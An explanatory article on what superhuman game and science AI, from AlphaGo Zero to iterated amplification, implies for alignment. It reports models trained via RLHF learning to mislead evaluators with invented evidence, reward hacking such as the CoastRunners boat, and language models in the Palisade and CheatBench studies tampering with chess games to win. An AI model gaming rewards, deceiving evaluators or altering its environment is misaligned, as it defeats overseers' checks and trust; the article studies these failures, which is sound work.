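# What superhuman game and science AI shows about alignment beyond human level

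## Training systems beyond what people can judge

A few computer programs now do particular tasks better than any person can. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the laboratory DeepMind, plays the board game Go at a level no human player has reached. AlphaFold, from the same laboratory, predicts the shapes of proteins. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, have begun to find proofs that mathematicians had looked for and missed. These programs matter to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers and users want, because much of alignment practice relies on people to judge whether what a system produces is good. This works less well as the system becomes better at the task than the people judging it. AlphaGo Zero, however, learned which moves were good from the results of its games, so nobody at DeepMind had to tell it.

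Researchers disagree about how widely this method applies and how relevant it is to alignment. Readers will need a few terms to follow the disagreement.

### Reward, policy and verifier

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something and receives a number called the reward, and the training procedure then adjusts the system so that choices with high rewards become more likely. The system's policy is the rule it uses to choose, and is now usually a neural network. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) writes a policy as a conditional probability π(y | x), the chance of giving response y to prompt x, and the reward as a function r(x, y) that assigns a single number to the pair. For a Go program, x is the position on the board and y is the next move, but the reward arrives only when the game is over.

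The score used in training can come from people rating outputs or from a verifier, which is any automatic procedure that scores an output without a person judging it. The rules of Go are a verifier, and so is a set of software tests. A reward model also runs automatically, but it is a neural network trained to predict people's ratings, so it counts as an indirect form of human judgment.

### The limit set by demonstrations

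Most systems learn by imitation before they are trained with rewards. A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, and then to reproduce curated examples of good responses to instructions. Both stages measure success by how closely the model's output matches the training text, so an answer better than the example counts as an error, just as a worse one does.

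In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind wrote that expert data "may impose a ceiling" on a system trained to copy it. To test this, they trained two networks with AlphaGo Zero's design. One learned to predict the moves of human experts, and the other learned only from games against itself. The imitator was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but it lost to the self-taught player within the first 24 hours of training. Satinder Singh, a computer scientist who took no part in the work, said in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* that for a system that imitates humans, "the best you can do is learn to imitate humans".

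The ceiling on learning from human data applies to systems that have nothing except imitation to learn from. The version of AlphaGo that defeated the champion Lee Sedol began by imitating expert moves, then improved by playing against itself. A later version, AlphaGo Master, also drew on human data and beat top professionals 60 games to 0. Whether language models are nearing the ceiling is more contested. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) expect the next superhuman abilities to come mostly from agents' own experience. Crouse (2025), in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, quotes their view that what human data can teach about mathematics, coding and science is "rapidly approaching a limit". This is a forecast rather than a measurement, and Silver and Sutton have both spent their careers on reinforcement learning.

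### The limit set by ratings

Ratings should do better than demonstrations, since people can often recognise good work that they could not have produced. The standard way to train on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training pushes the policy toward responses that the reward model scores highly. However, raters can only reward what looks right to them.

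*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether a human evaluator approves it, and the score that training increases. The researchers trained small language models (7 billion parameters) to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, tasks where they could establish the right answer independently. Human evaluators had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program. After RLHF, approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programs, but correctness barely changed. With one of the reward models, evaluators accepted 41.0 percent of wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1 percent after it. The models had learned to invent supporting evidence or pick it selectively, and to argue consistently for false conclusions.

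The evaluators were rushed, and the models were weak by the standards of 2026. With a few hours, an evaluator would have caught more errors. But the time limit is a reasonable stand-in for the situation that worries alignment researchers, in which the work is too hard for the person checking it.

Shapira and colleagues give a mathematical account of how such a bias grows. They study sycophancy, the tendency of a model to endorse what the user believes even when it is false. RLHF usually maximizes reward while charging a penalty for straying from the original policy, and the ideal solution has a simple form:

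π_new(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · e^(β·r(x, y))

Training multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and a larger β favors high-reward responses more strongly. Suppose a model endorses some false belief 30 percent of the time, and the reward model scores every endorsement one point above every correction. The formula raises endorsement to about 54 percent with β = 1, 76 percent with β = 2, and 96 percent with β = 4, so a modest difference in reward can make the model endorse the belief almost every time. If the model almost never endorses the belief before training, moderate pressure will leave endorsement rare.

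Human raters' preference for agreeable responses is smaller than usually suggested. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets of human choices between responses. Raters chose the more agreeable response more often, but by only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and ties were the most common result. The margin depended heavily on who was rating and what the task asked of them. When the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, voters on the public site Chatbot Arena favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while annotators in a project designed to collect diverse values favored the less agreeable one by 2.3 points.

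*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three open models, using three benchmarks, and found most of it in place before any preference training began. Preference training raised the score in 4 of 9 comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. These models have at most 8 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest systems. Still, this result and the Meta study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues make it hard to maintain that ratings are the main source of sycophancy. Much of it seems to come from imitation, because a model that copies a teacher's skills also copies its faults.

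Even so, human ratings can't reliably guide training beyond human level. Developers can reduce the bias toward flattery by choosing raters and instructions more carefully. But in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, conscientious, paid evaluators missed errors that a better rating form would not have helped them see.

### Verifiers and their errors

AlphaGo Zero avoided both limits. It started from random play, knowing only the rules, and played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. At the end of each game, a program applied the rules and returned +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, and no person graded any move. The resulting player won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

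Most tasks don't have a scorer that clean. For example, a verifier might run three tests on a program meant to sort numbers in ascending order: [3, 1, 2] must return [1, 2, 3], [5, 4] must return [4, 5], and an empty list must return an empty list. The designer wants a program that sorts, but the verifier only counts how many of the three tests the program passes. That count is a proxy, a measurable quantity that training optimizes in place of what the designer wants.

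A program that sorts the list but drops repeated numbers passes all three tests, because none of them contains a repeat. It is still wrong, since it returns 1, 2 when given 2, 2, 1. A verifier is sound if it never accepts a wrong output, so this one is unsound, and the program is a false positive. A worse false positive could sort nothing and just store the three expected answers. If training settles on such a program, it has produced reward hacking, which is getting a high score in a way the designer did not intend and would not accept.

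A verifier can also reject a correct output, which is called a false negative. Suppose the tests compare printed text and expect a space after every comma, but the instructions never mentioned spaces. A correct program that prints "1,2,3" will fail. A verifier that never rejects a correct output is called complete. False negatives mostly slow training down, since good attempts go unrewarded. False positives are more dangerous, because training then reinforces the wrong outputs that the verifier accepted.

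How much harm an unsound verifier does depends on what it is checking. Three tests may be enough for a student who is honestly trying to sort a list, but they are a poor target for a system that generates millions of attempts and keeps whatever passes, especially if it finds easy wrong programs before the right one. The programming half of the experiment by Wen and colleagues showed this. Their evaluators typically checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own, so the researchers imitated them and rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available for each problem, out of about 34 on average. This automatic reward had the same weakness as the evaluators, and the model learned to write programs that were partly wrong but still passed every test the evaluators came up with.

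### Superhuman on average

A superhuman system performs better on average than the best people at a task under ordinary conditions. It may still make mistakes or be beaten.

Go programs illustrate the difference between average and worst-case performance well because their strength is measured numerically. An Elo rating summarises the results of games within a pool of players, and a 200-point gap corresponds to about a 75 percent chance of winning. Silver and colleagues put the final AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 and the version that beat Lee Sedol at 3,739. By the usual Elo formula, that gap implies roughly one loss in four thousand games, but this prediction holds for opponents that resemble those in the pool. The rating reflects something like a program's average chance of winning against the opponents it has met, whereas its worst-case performance is its lowest chance of winning against any possible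 opponent, including those nobody has built yet.

High average performance guarantees almost nothing about the worst case. If an odd line of play comes up in one game in a thousand, a program can lose every one of those games and still win 99.9 percent overall. Its weaknesses also may not be where a human teacher would look for them. Beginners at Go are taught capturing sequences called "ladders" in their first lessons, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training, well after it had learned subtler ideas. Weak programs have since beaten superhuman Go engines by steering them into positions that ordinary opponents do not create.

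### From AlphaGo to the Riemann Hypothesis, and two claims

Such systems go back about ten years. AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol in March 2016, and the paper on AlphaGo Zero followed in October 2017. Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to the timeline kept by Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops the proof-checking language Lean. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is too long for any person to check, but Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean community certified it by machine the next day.

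People draw two different claims from this record. The first, about capability, is that developers can train systems to perform above human level without humans judging the outputs. This looks settled for Go, but it is still unclear how many other tasks allow it and how much human judgment comes back in when developers choose what to verify.

The other claim is that aligning systems above human level is hard mainly in domains where no verifier exists. The work of Shapira and colleagues contains a decent argument for this. If a verifier rewards wrong answers, its designers specified it badly and can try to fix it. But if a reward model favors agreement because raters do, it is working as designed, and more ratings of the same kind will reproduce the bias.

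The word "mainly" is the weak point of the claim. Verifiers can have gaps that nobody notices until a system has exploited them, and a verifier for one kind of behavior may not cover the rest. Two of the models that Yang and colleagues studied were trained further, after preference training, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Sycophancy rose during that stage in five of six comparisons, mostly by small amounts but in one case by almost 12 points. Results from two small models without a control group prove very little, but the increase is not surprising, because a program that marks mathematics answers cannot detect whether the model echoes a user's politics.

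## Win conditions as objectives

Few goals are as exact as winning at chess or Go. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from a single number per game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) explains that a program scored the final position as it had for AlphaGo Zero, except that a draw now counted as 0. The score showed whether AlphaZero had won, which was what DeepMind wanted it to do, so there was no gap between the goal and the score for training to exploit.

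That depends on four conditions:

1. The designer wants a win and nothing more, however narrow or ugly it is.
2. A program can work out the winner from the final position.
3. Training rewards the result itself, rather than points that players usually collect on the way to it.
4. The system can affect the result only by making legal moves.

In chess and Go, both players also see the whole board, and a computer can simulate the game perfectly. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) gives these as reasons why AI does so well at games. These features make a game easier to learn, but the score can be just as exact without them. Poker players can't see each other's cards, but their winnings are still an exact score. In January 2017 the poker program Libratus finished a 20-day competition $1.7 million ahead of four professionals.

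### Slack moves

AlphaGo won the first two games of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, though commentators described some of its moves as "slack", meaning they gave away points for no obvious reason. A professional said this of move 80 in the first game, according to Kierulf in *Four More Games*, and commentators said it of move 167 in the second.

AlphaGo maximized its probability of winning and ignored the margin. The match rules gave the second player 7.5 points in compensation (Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*). The half point rules out ties. Suppose one move gives a 99 percent chance of winning by half a point, and another gives a 97 percent chance of winning by 20 points. AlphaGo takes the first, though many people would take the second. Kierulf wondered whether move 80 was a choice of this kind, which gave up a few points to remove a risk.

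When a program is far ahead, almost every move wins, so it has little basis for choosing among them. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) describes this in an AlphaZero program that played Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. In one position that Black had practically won, the program rated most moves above 0.98 on a scale from −1 to 1, and it took longer than necessary to finish in 49 of 100 continuations. This also made the program hard to assess, because a wasted move could mean either that it had missed the winning idea or that it could still win later. The researchers therefore had to build positions in which only the right move would win.

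*SAI* (2019) measured slack play in Go. It compared Leela Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaGo Zero's design, with SAI, a program that aims for high scores. Both played the same weak opponent, and Leela Zero won more often but by smaller margins. Two strong amateurs, who did not know which program had played which game, then checked 20 of each program's wins for suboptimal moves. They found none in 18 of SAI's games, compared with 11 of Leela Zero's.

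*SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) describes a different problem that would arise from rewarding the margin instead. Suppose a safe move wins by half a point 95 percent of the time and otherwise loses by half a point, for an expected margin of 0.45 points. A risky move that wins by 60 points 20 percent of the time and otherwise loses by 10 has an expected margin of 4 points, so a program trained on the margin would choose it and lose 80 percent of the time. According to *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022), the Go engine KataGo compromises by maximizing a weighted sum of the win rate and a function of the score difference. But the rules of Go don't determine the weights, so the objective again depends on human judgment, this time about how much a large win is worth.

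Chess has a subtler version of the problem, because AlphaZero's training rewarded something slightly different from beating people. AlphaZero estimates the expected result, which is the probability of a win minus the probability of a loss, so a certain draw is worth the same as an even gamble between winning and losing. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) shows a position in which AlphaZero, playing Black, forced an immediate draw. A grandmaster objected that Black could have played on at no risk and won if White made a mistake. AlphaZero had learned from games against itself, where such mistakes are rare, and it rated the drawing moves equally.

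The win condition is still a sound objective for a designer who only wants wins. Slack moves matter only to someone who also wanted instructive games, quick finishes or large margins but left them out of the reward.

### Counting the score in Go

People decide who has won a game of Go partly by agreement. They usually stop when neither side can gain anything more, agree which stones are "dead" (their owner could not save them), and remove those stones before counting. A program that plays millions of games against itself needs a rule that works without agreement. The Tromp-Taylor rules, a formal version of Go named after John Tromp and Bill Taylor, provide one by treating every stone still on the board as alive. Players score one point for each of their stones and one for each empty spot that connects only to their stones.

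The two methods can score the same position differently. Suppose Black has walled off a corner of 12 points, with one hopeless white stone inside. Two people would remove the stone and give Black 12 points. Under Tromp-Taylor, White scores one point for the stone, and nobody scores the 11 empty points because they touch both colors. This 13-point swing is enough to change the winner of a close game. Black can avoid it by capturing the stone before the game ends, which loses no points if White keeps passing.

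A program can compute the Tromp-Taylor score perfectly, so the score exactly measures success for anyone who wants to win under those rules. But it is an unusually good proxy for a designer who had the human scoring convention in mind, not an exact measure. A weak program later exploited this difference to beat KataGo by getting it to pass too early.

### CoastRunners

The gap is larger when training rewards something other than the result. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race.

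OpenAI's agent in a boat-racing game found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to when they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and didn't finish the race, yet on average it scored 20 percent more than human players. The program counted the points correctly, but points were the wrong measure for OpenAI to choose because the agent could earn a high score without finishing.

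Points are still useful because a boat that steers at random will hardly ever finish a race, so a reward for finishing would come too rarely to teach it much. Self-play avoids this problem in board games. When two equally bad players meet, one of them usually wins, and the result gives some evidence about which moves were better. A racing agent that trains alone has no such opponent, so its designers are tempted to reward steps along the way, a practice called reward shaping.

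DeepMind (2020) treats CoastRunners as a case where reward shaping changed which behavior was best. Shaping avoids this if it is "potential-based", which roughly means that the agent gains reward for progress and loses the same amount when it goes back. A boat that sailed in a circle would then earn nothing, but the targets in CoastRunners gave reward on every lap.

### Acting outside the board

In all these examples, the system could only play the game. AlphaZero's training program accepted only legal moves, so every win it recorded came from playing. A language model that can use a computer may also be able to access the software that runs the game.

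In a study that TIME reported on in February 2025, Palisade Research asked seven language models to beat Stockfish, a chess engine much stronger than any of them or any person. The researchers ran hundreds of trials with each model and gave it a text box to reason in before it moved. Without any hint from the researchers, OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat by interfering with the game in 37 percent of trials, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 11 percent. Only o1-preview succeeded, in 6 percent of trials. In one case it had written that the task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game".

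These rates are approximate. Developers can change a model during a study without telling anyone. Preliminary tests of o1-preview showed higher rates, but the researchers excluded those results after the rates fell. Two newer OpenAI models, o1 and o3-mini, never tried to cheat. The task was nearly impossible to complete honestly, so it is unclear how a model that took the researchers' instruction seriously should have interpreted it.

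*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests from the Center for AI Safety, deals with some of these problems. In its board-game tasks, models started from one of 30 chess or 20 Go positions that favored them and played against Stockfish or KataGo, which was presented as an agent run by another model. Each model had an hour and could restart the game up to six times. The instructions described a tournament meant to evaluate the model's own playing ability, but did not explicitly forbid outside help. Files that the model could read contained a clue to where it could get such help. Finding the clue did not count as cheating, but any attempt to use it or to alter the game did.

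Grok 4.7 tried to cheat in every game, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 93 percent, GPT-6 Sol in 82 percent, Muse Spark 1.3 in 50 percent, Kimi K3 in 34 percent, GPT-6 Astra in 25 percent and Claude Fable 5.1 in 2 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro never tried, but DeepSeek's model is a poor example of honesty because it cheated every time in several of the benchmark's other categories.

The wording of the task strongly affects how often models cheat. Phan and colleagues also repeated another group's chess test, in which models were told that it measured the ability to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms". GPT-6 Astra cheated in 90 percent of 20 games and Claude Fable 5.1 in 30 percent. When the researchers changed that sentence to refer to chess ability with other players, the rates fell to 15 percent and zero. So some of what looks like cheating in these experiments is probably a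 response to a demand that no honest player could meet, and the same may be true of the Palisade results. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3.8 Flash still tried to cheat in 87 percent of CheatBench's chess games after the researchers added "Don't cheat!" to the instructions.

The definition of a win was the same as in AlphaZero's training, but a win no longer guaranteed that the system had outplayed its opponent. Whether a verifier is sound depends on what the system can do as well as on the check itself. The guarantee holds when the system can only make legal moves. If it can also alter the game or consult a stronger engine, it may win without playing well, and the win is then only a proxy for good play. Developers face the same problem when they train language models against software tests that the models can tamper with.

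### Whether the policy pursues the reward

A correct reward does not guarantee a good policy. In the fourth game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo was in a strong position until Lee's move 78, which it answered with a mistake. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) attributes the mistake to Lee's move being so unlike the game situations AlphaGo had met before that the search failed to recognize its importance. Experts judged AlphaGo's next several moves to be poor, and it later made threats that Lee could easily refute. Kierulf, in *Wishful Thinking*, links these threats to AlphaGo maximizing its chance of winning, which worked well only while that chance was good.

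The rules scored AlphaGo's game as a loss, so if the same position had come up in training, the result would have pushed the policy away from that mistake. More training would not have helped the boat in CoastRunners, because it was already doing what its reward function rewarded and could only have learned to circle faster.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, separates the two kinds of failure. In its specification problems, the reward the agent sees differs from a separate measure of what the designer wants. In its robustness problems, the reward is right but hard to keep earning when conditions change. Two standard learning agents became good at collecting the visible reward, but they did badly on the designer's measure in the specification problems and struggled to earn the full reward in the robustness problems. A policy can also fail in a new situation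 because it has learned a different goal that happened to match the reward throughout training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

It is harder to tell which kind of failure the cheating at chess represents. Neither Palisade nor the CheatBench researchers trained the models they tested. They instructed the models to win, but outsiders don't know exactly what the companies had rewarded during training. Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade, told TIME that rewarding models for solving hard problems trains them "to be relentless". If the training rewarded shortcuts, the reward was wrong. But a model could also have trained under a sound reward, on tasks that offered no shortcuts, and first encountered one in a chess game. The cheating rates alone can't show which explanation is right, and a developer would need to know that before deciding whether to change the reward or train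 on more varied situations.

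## AlphaGo Zero's training loop and iterated amplification

A game of Go often lasts more than 200 moves, and the result alone doesn't show which of them were good. AlphaGo Zero could learn from results because it paired a neural network, which evaluated positions quickly, with a slower search that looked ahead. The search usually chose better moves than the network did by itself. DeepMind therefore trained the network to predict the search's choices, ran the search with the improved network, and repeated this many times. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a similar loop for training AI systems on tasks with no game result or other verifier.

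### The network and the search

The network takes a board position and returns two outputs, both meaningless before training. The first is a list of probabilities, p, for playing at each point on the board or passing, which predicts the move AlphaGo Zero will choose. The second is a value, v, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, which estimates the result for the player about to move.

To choose a move, AlphaGo Zero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising continuations and counts how often it has visited each one. Silver and colleagues gave it 1,600 simulations per move during training, which took about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation has three steps:

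1. From the current position, the search follows the highest-scoring move at each turn until it reaches a position it has not examined before.
2. The network evaluates the new position, unless the game has ended there, in which case the rules score it.
3. The search adds one visit to every move along the path and includes the new value in each move's average.

The score of a move a in position s is Q(s, a) + U(s, a). Q is the average value of the simulations that have gone through the move, and U is an exploration bonus:

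U(s, a) = c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

P(s, a) is the network's probability for the move, N(s, a) is the number of visits to it, and N(s) is the total number of visits to all moves in that position. The constant c sets how widely the search explores. The bonus is large for moves with high probability and few visits. It shrinks as a move's visits accumulate, so the search eventually chooses moves mainly by their average value.

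AlphaGo Zero then picks its move based on how many times the search visited each one. A move can have a high average value after one or two lucky simulations, but it gets many visits only if its value stays high as the search looks deeper. For the first 30 moves of each training game, AlphaGo Zero chooses at random in proportion to the visits, so that the games vary. After that, it always plays the most visited move.

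### A position with three legal moves

Suppose a position has three legal moves, and the network gives A a probability of 70 percent, B 20 percent and C 10 percent. But C is the best move, and the network's value estimate shows this once the search reaches the position after C. To keep the arithmetic simple, let c be 1, and let every simulation return 0.1 after A, −0.2 after B and 0.5 after C. In a real search, these values would change as it went deeper. A move's average counts as 0 until its first visit.

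The first four simulations go to A because the network favors it. At the fifth, A scores 0.1 + 0.7 × 2 / 5 = 0.38 and B scores 0.2 × 2 / 1 = 0.40, so the search tries B. The result is poor, and the search goes back to A. By the twelfth simulation A has ten visits and its score has dropped to 0.31, while the bonus for C, still unvisited, has risen to 0.33. The search tries C, finds a value of 0.5, and spends all its remaining simulations there. After 40 simulations the visits look like this:

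| Move | Network's probability | Value found by the search | Visits | Share of visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1 | 10 | 25% |
| B | 20% | −0.2 | 1 | 2.5% |
| C | 10% | 0.5 | 29 | 72.5% |

Training then moves the network's probabilities toward the last column. The search found that C was good by applying the same network to later positions instead of guessing from the current one, without an outside label for the move. The next time a similar position comes up, the network will favor C from the start, and the search can use its simulations to explore the moves that follow.

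This could fail if the network gave C a probability close to zero, because the search might then never try it. DeepMind guarded against this during self-play by mixing random noise into the probabilities at the current position. The noise made up a quarter of the total.

### Learning from the search and the result

AlphaGo Zero ran this search for both players throughout each training game. For every position, it stored the shares of visits, written π, and later added the game's result for the player to move, written z (+1 or −1). Training adjusted the network to reduce a quantity called the loss:

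loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the network's value estimate, v, and the result. When v is 0.1, the term is 0.81 if the player wins and 1.21 if the player loses. A single result is weak evidence about a position, because either player may have made a mistake later, but over millions of games the estimates move toward the average result.

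The second term compares the network's probability for each legal move with that move's share of the search's visits, and sums the results. In the example, it starts at 1.80 and would fall to its minimum of 0.67 if the probabilities matched those shares exactly. The last term, scaled by a small constant k, penalizes large parameters θ, which makes the network less likely to memorize its training games.

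The network learned to choose moves from the search, and to evaluate positions from game results scored by the rules of Go. In the three-day run, DeepMind updated it 700,000 times, each time with 2,048 positions from the latest 500,000 games. After every 1,000 updates, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it in self-play only if it won more than 55 percent of them.

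To save computation, AlphaGo Zero resigned games that it rated as lost, so the network's own estimate decided the results of those games. To check these estimates, DeepMind made it play a tenth of its games to the end, and set the threshold for resigning so that fewer than 5 percent of resigned games could have been won.

### How much the search adds

After a longer training run of 40 days, Silver and colleagues tested the network with and without the search. The network alone, playing the move it rated most likely, had an Elo rating of 3,055. With the search, it reached 5,185. By the usual Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, though that prediction is too extreme to check by playing games.

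The network alone was still a strong player, rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, the program that had beaten the European champion in 2015 with a search running on 176 graphics processors. Training had therefore transferred a lot of the search's skill to the network, but far from all of it. The full program, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11.

Anthony, Tian and Barber at University College London independently invented nearly the same method, which they called expert iteration (*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, 2017). The search is the "expert" and the network is its "apprentice". The first version of their paper appeared after DeepMind had submitted the AlphaGo Zero paper but before it was published.

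"Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search" tested expert iteration on Hex with a 9-by-9 board. Search guided by a trained network won 97 percent of games against the same search without one. Doubling the simulations in the plain search gave it only a 56 percent win rate over the original, so the network helped far more than the extra simulations did. The final program won 75.3 percent of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when both used 10,000 simulations per move. Later in training, the network playing without search did better than the network-guided search that had been used to train it earlier, which allows the loop to keep improving.

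AlphaZero showed that the method also worked for chess and shogi. DeepMind used the same algorithm and nearly the same settings for all three games, but trained a separate network for each. Silver and colleagues also simplified the loop by updating one network continually, without the 55 percent test, and stopped using the fact that rotating a Go board doesn't change the position's meaning. In its first 100-game matches, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish at chess, and won 90, drew 2 and lost 8 against the shogi engine Elmo. At Go, it beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40.

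Those matches allowed one minute per move. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reported a larger test with three hours per game and the kind of hardware Stockfish had used in its championship. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also won 91.2 percent of its games against Elmo and 61 percent against AlphaGo Zero. It examined about 60,000 chess positions per second, and Stockfish about 60 million. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to show that one method could be both general and strong, though it was general only among games with exact rules and results.

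### Christiano's proposal

Christiano (2017) described AlphaGo Zero as a "proof-of-concept of a promising alignment strategy" in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, written the day after DeepMind announced the system. His proposal, iterated amplification, starts with a fast model that can answer only simple questions. To answer a harder question, a person breaks it into parts, asks copies of the model about each part, and combines their answers. This step is called amplification because the person and the copies together can do more than the model alone. Distillation then trains the model to give the combined system's answer directly, and the person uses copies of the improved model in the next round.

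*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to denote a person who answers questions with access to a model M. Training makes M imitate Amp(M), and this target improves as M does because Amp(M) includes M. In AlphaGo Zero, the network corresponds to M and the tree search to amplification. Training the network on the search's visit counts corresponds to distillation.

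*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. A person could ask some copies of the model to compare costs, others to estimate how well each design serves different groups of passengers, and others to look for risks. Each of these questions could be broken down further. The person would still have to decide how to weigh cost against reliability, and the model would learn such value judgments along with the skills.

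The method depends on a group of copies, coordinated by a person, doing better than one copy. Christiano and colleagues point out that even if ten copies together do only 10 percent better than one, their answers are still useful for training. Human organizations are some evidence that a group can do better, since they often achieve more than any one member could, despite conflicts of interest that identical copies might not have.

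This loop is appealing for alignment because it doesn't need a reward function. Christiano worried that nobody knows how to write one that tracks what people care about. If designers could find an amplification step that makes a model more capable and keeps it aligned, they could repeat it to produce a powerful, aligned system. He did not think tree search was such a step outside games, because a search that strongly maximizes a flawed measure of success will find its flaws. Letting a model think for longer seemed more promising to him, provided that the model was close enough to aligned at the start.

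He mistakenly says that AlphaGo Zero's amplification step includes "using a rollout to see who wins", and the mistake affects the comparison. A rollout is a fast, random game played to the end, and Silver and Hassabis's *AlphaGo Zero* (2017) says that the program doesn't use them. His post can also be read as saying that DeepMind trained the network first and added the search afterwards, as it had with AlphaGo Fan, but AlphaGo Zero searched throughout its training games.

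These corrections don't change the loop that Christiano wanted to borrow, since he also describes the network as trained toward a target that improves with it. But without rollouts, AlphaGo Zero's search depends mostly on the network's own value estimates, which the result of the game corrects later through the first term of the loss. The two parts that Christiano's proposal copies, amplification and distillation, therefore leave out the game result, which is AlphaGo Zero's main source of outside information.

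### Experiments on algorithmic tasks

Christiano and colleagues tested whether the loop could work without that source. They chose five tasks for which a computer can calculate the right answer, such as finding the shortest path between two points in a network, but they didn't train the model on those answers. They used a short program instead of a person to break down each question.

One task used a permutation, a rule that sends each of 64 items to one of 64 positions, with no two sharing a position. The model had to predict where an item would end up after up to 63 applications of the rule. For 13 applications, the program would query a copy of the model for the item's position after 6, query it again for the position after another 6, and then look up the last step. At first the model's answers were random, so the program could get reliable answers only to questions that didn't need the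 model's help. Once the model learned those, the program could answer slightly harder questions, which the model then learned in turn.

The researchers trained a second network to imitate how the program broke down questions and combined answers. This reduced calls to the program, which stood in for a human expert whose time would be expensive. The five tasks needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls, while learning them directly from correct answers took tens of millions of examples. The amplified training needed somewhat more steps than direct learning and about twice as much computation per question, but it solved all five tasks.

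The experiment shows that this kind of training can be stable without a reward or a supply of correct answers to the full questions. But the program broke down questions in a way that was correct by design, so correct answers to the parts always led to a correct answer overall. It could also look up basic facts about each problem, such as where the permutation sends a particular item, and these facts were always right. In the shortest-path task, it also checked whether the proposed first step was a real connection, and returned a question mark if it wasn't.

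A person comparing transit systems would have few facts that reliable and might leave out an important question. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show whether people can break down interesting real tasks, and they leave that question to future work.

### Where corrections come from

One commenter on Christiano's post argued that tree search works as amplification partly because someone eventually wins the game, which keeps the network's predictions tied to actual results. Another asked whether amplification is grounded in a similar way, since a person must eventually answer the simplest questions without help. Someone replied that this does help when producing training data, but that a simulated game of Go has a winner even if both players move at random. A participant in the discussion also acknowledged that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification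 in general, and more likely to be stable.

Suppose the person comparing transit designs tends to forget maintenance costs. Even if the copies correctly answer every question they are asked, the model learns from the way the person combines those answers to prefer designs that are cheap to build and expensive to run. In the next round, the person consults copies that have the same bias. A city would discover the error when the repair bills arrived, but Christiano and colleagues estimate that such feedback takes about ten years. A Go program that overrated some type of position would start losing games from it within hours.

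Small errors can compound over many rounds if nothing corrects them. Suppose each round preserves 99 percent of whatever makes the system aligned, and the losses are independent. About 90 percent remains after 10 rounds, and 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent, after 50. Preserving 99.9 percent per round would leave about 95 percent after 50. No one can really measure alignment in percentages, though, and losses in practice might not be independent. A model that repeated the same mistake each round might get no worse after the first, or a single bad round could do most of the damage.

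If every round also repaired a tenth of what was missing, the system would settle at about 92 percent, however many rounds followed. AlphaGo Zero must have relied on some kind of repair, because it started with almost no quality and became superhuman. Its three-day run produced 700 versions of the network for testing. If each version had kept 99 percent of the previous one's quality, with no repair, less than a thousandth of the original quality would have remained.

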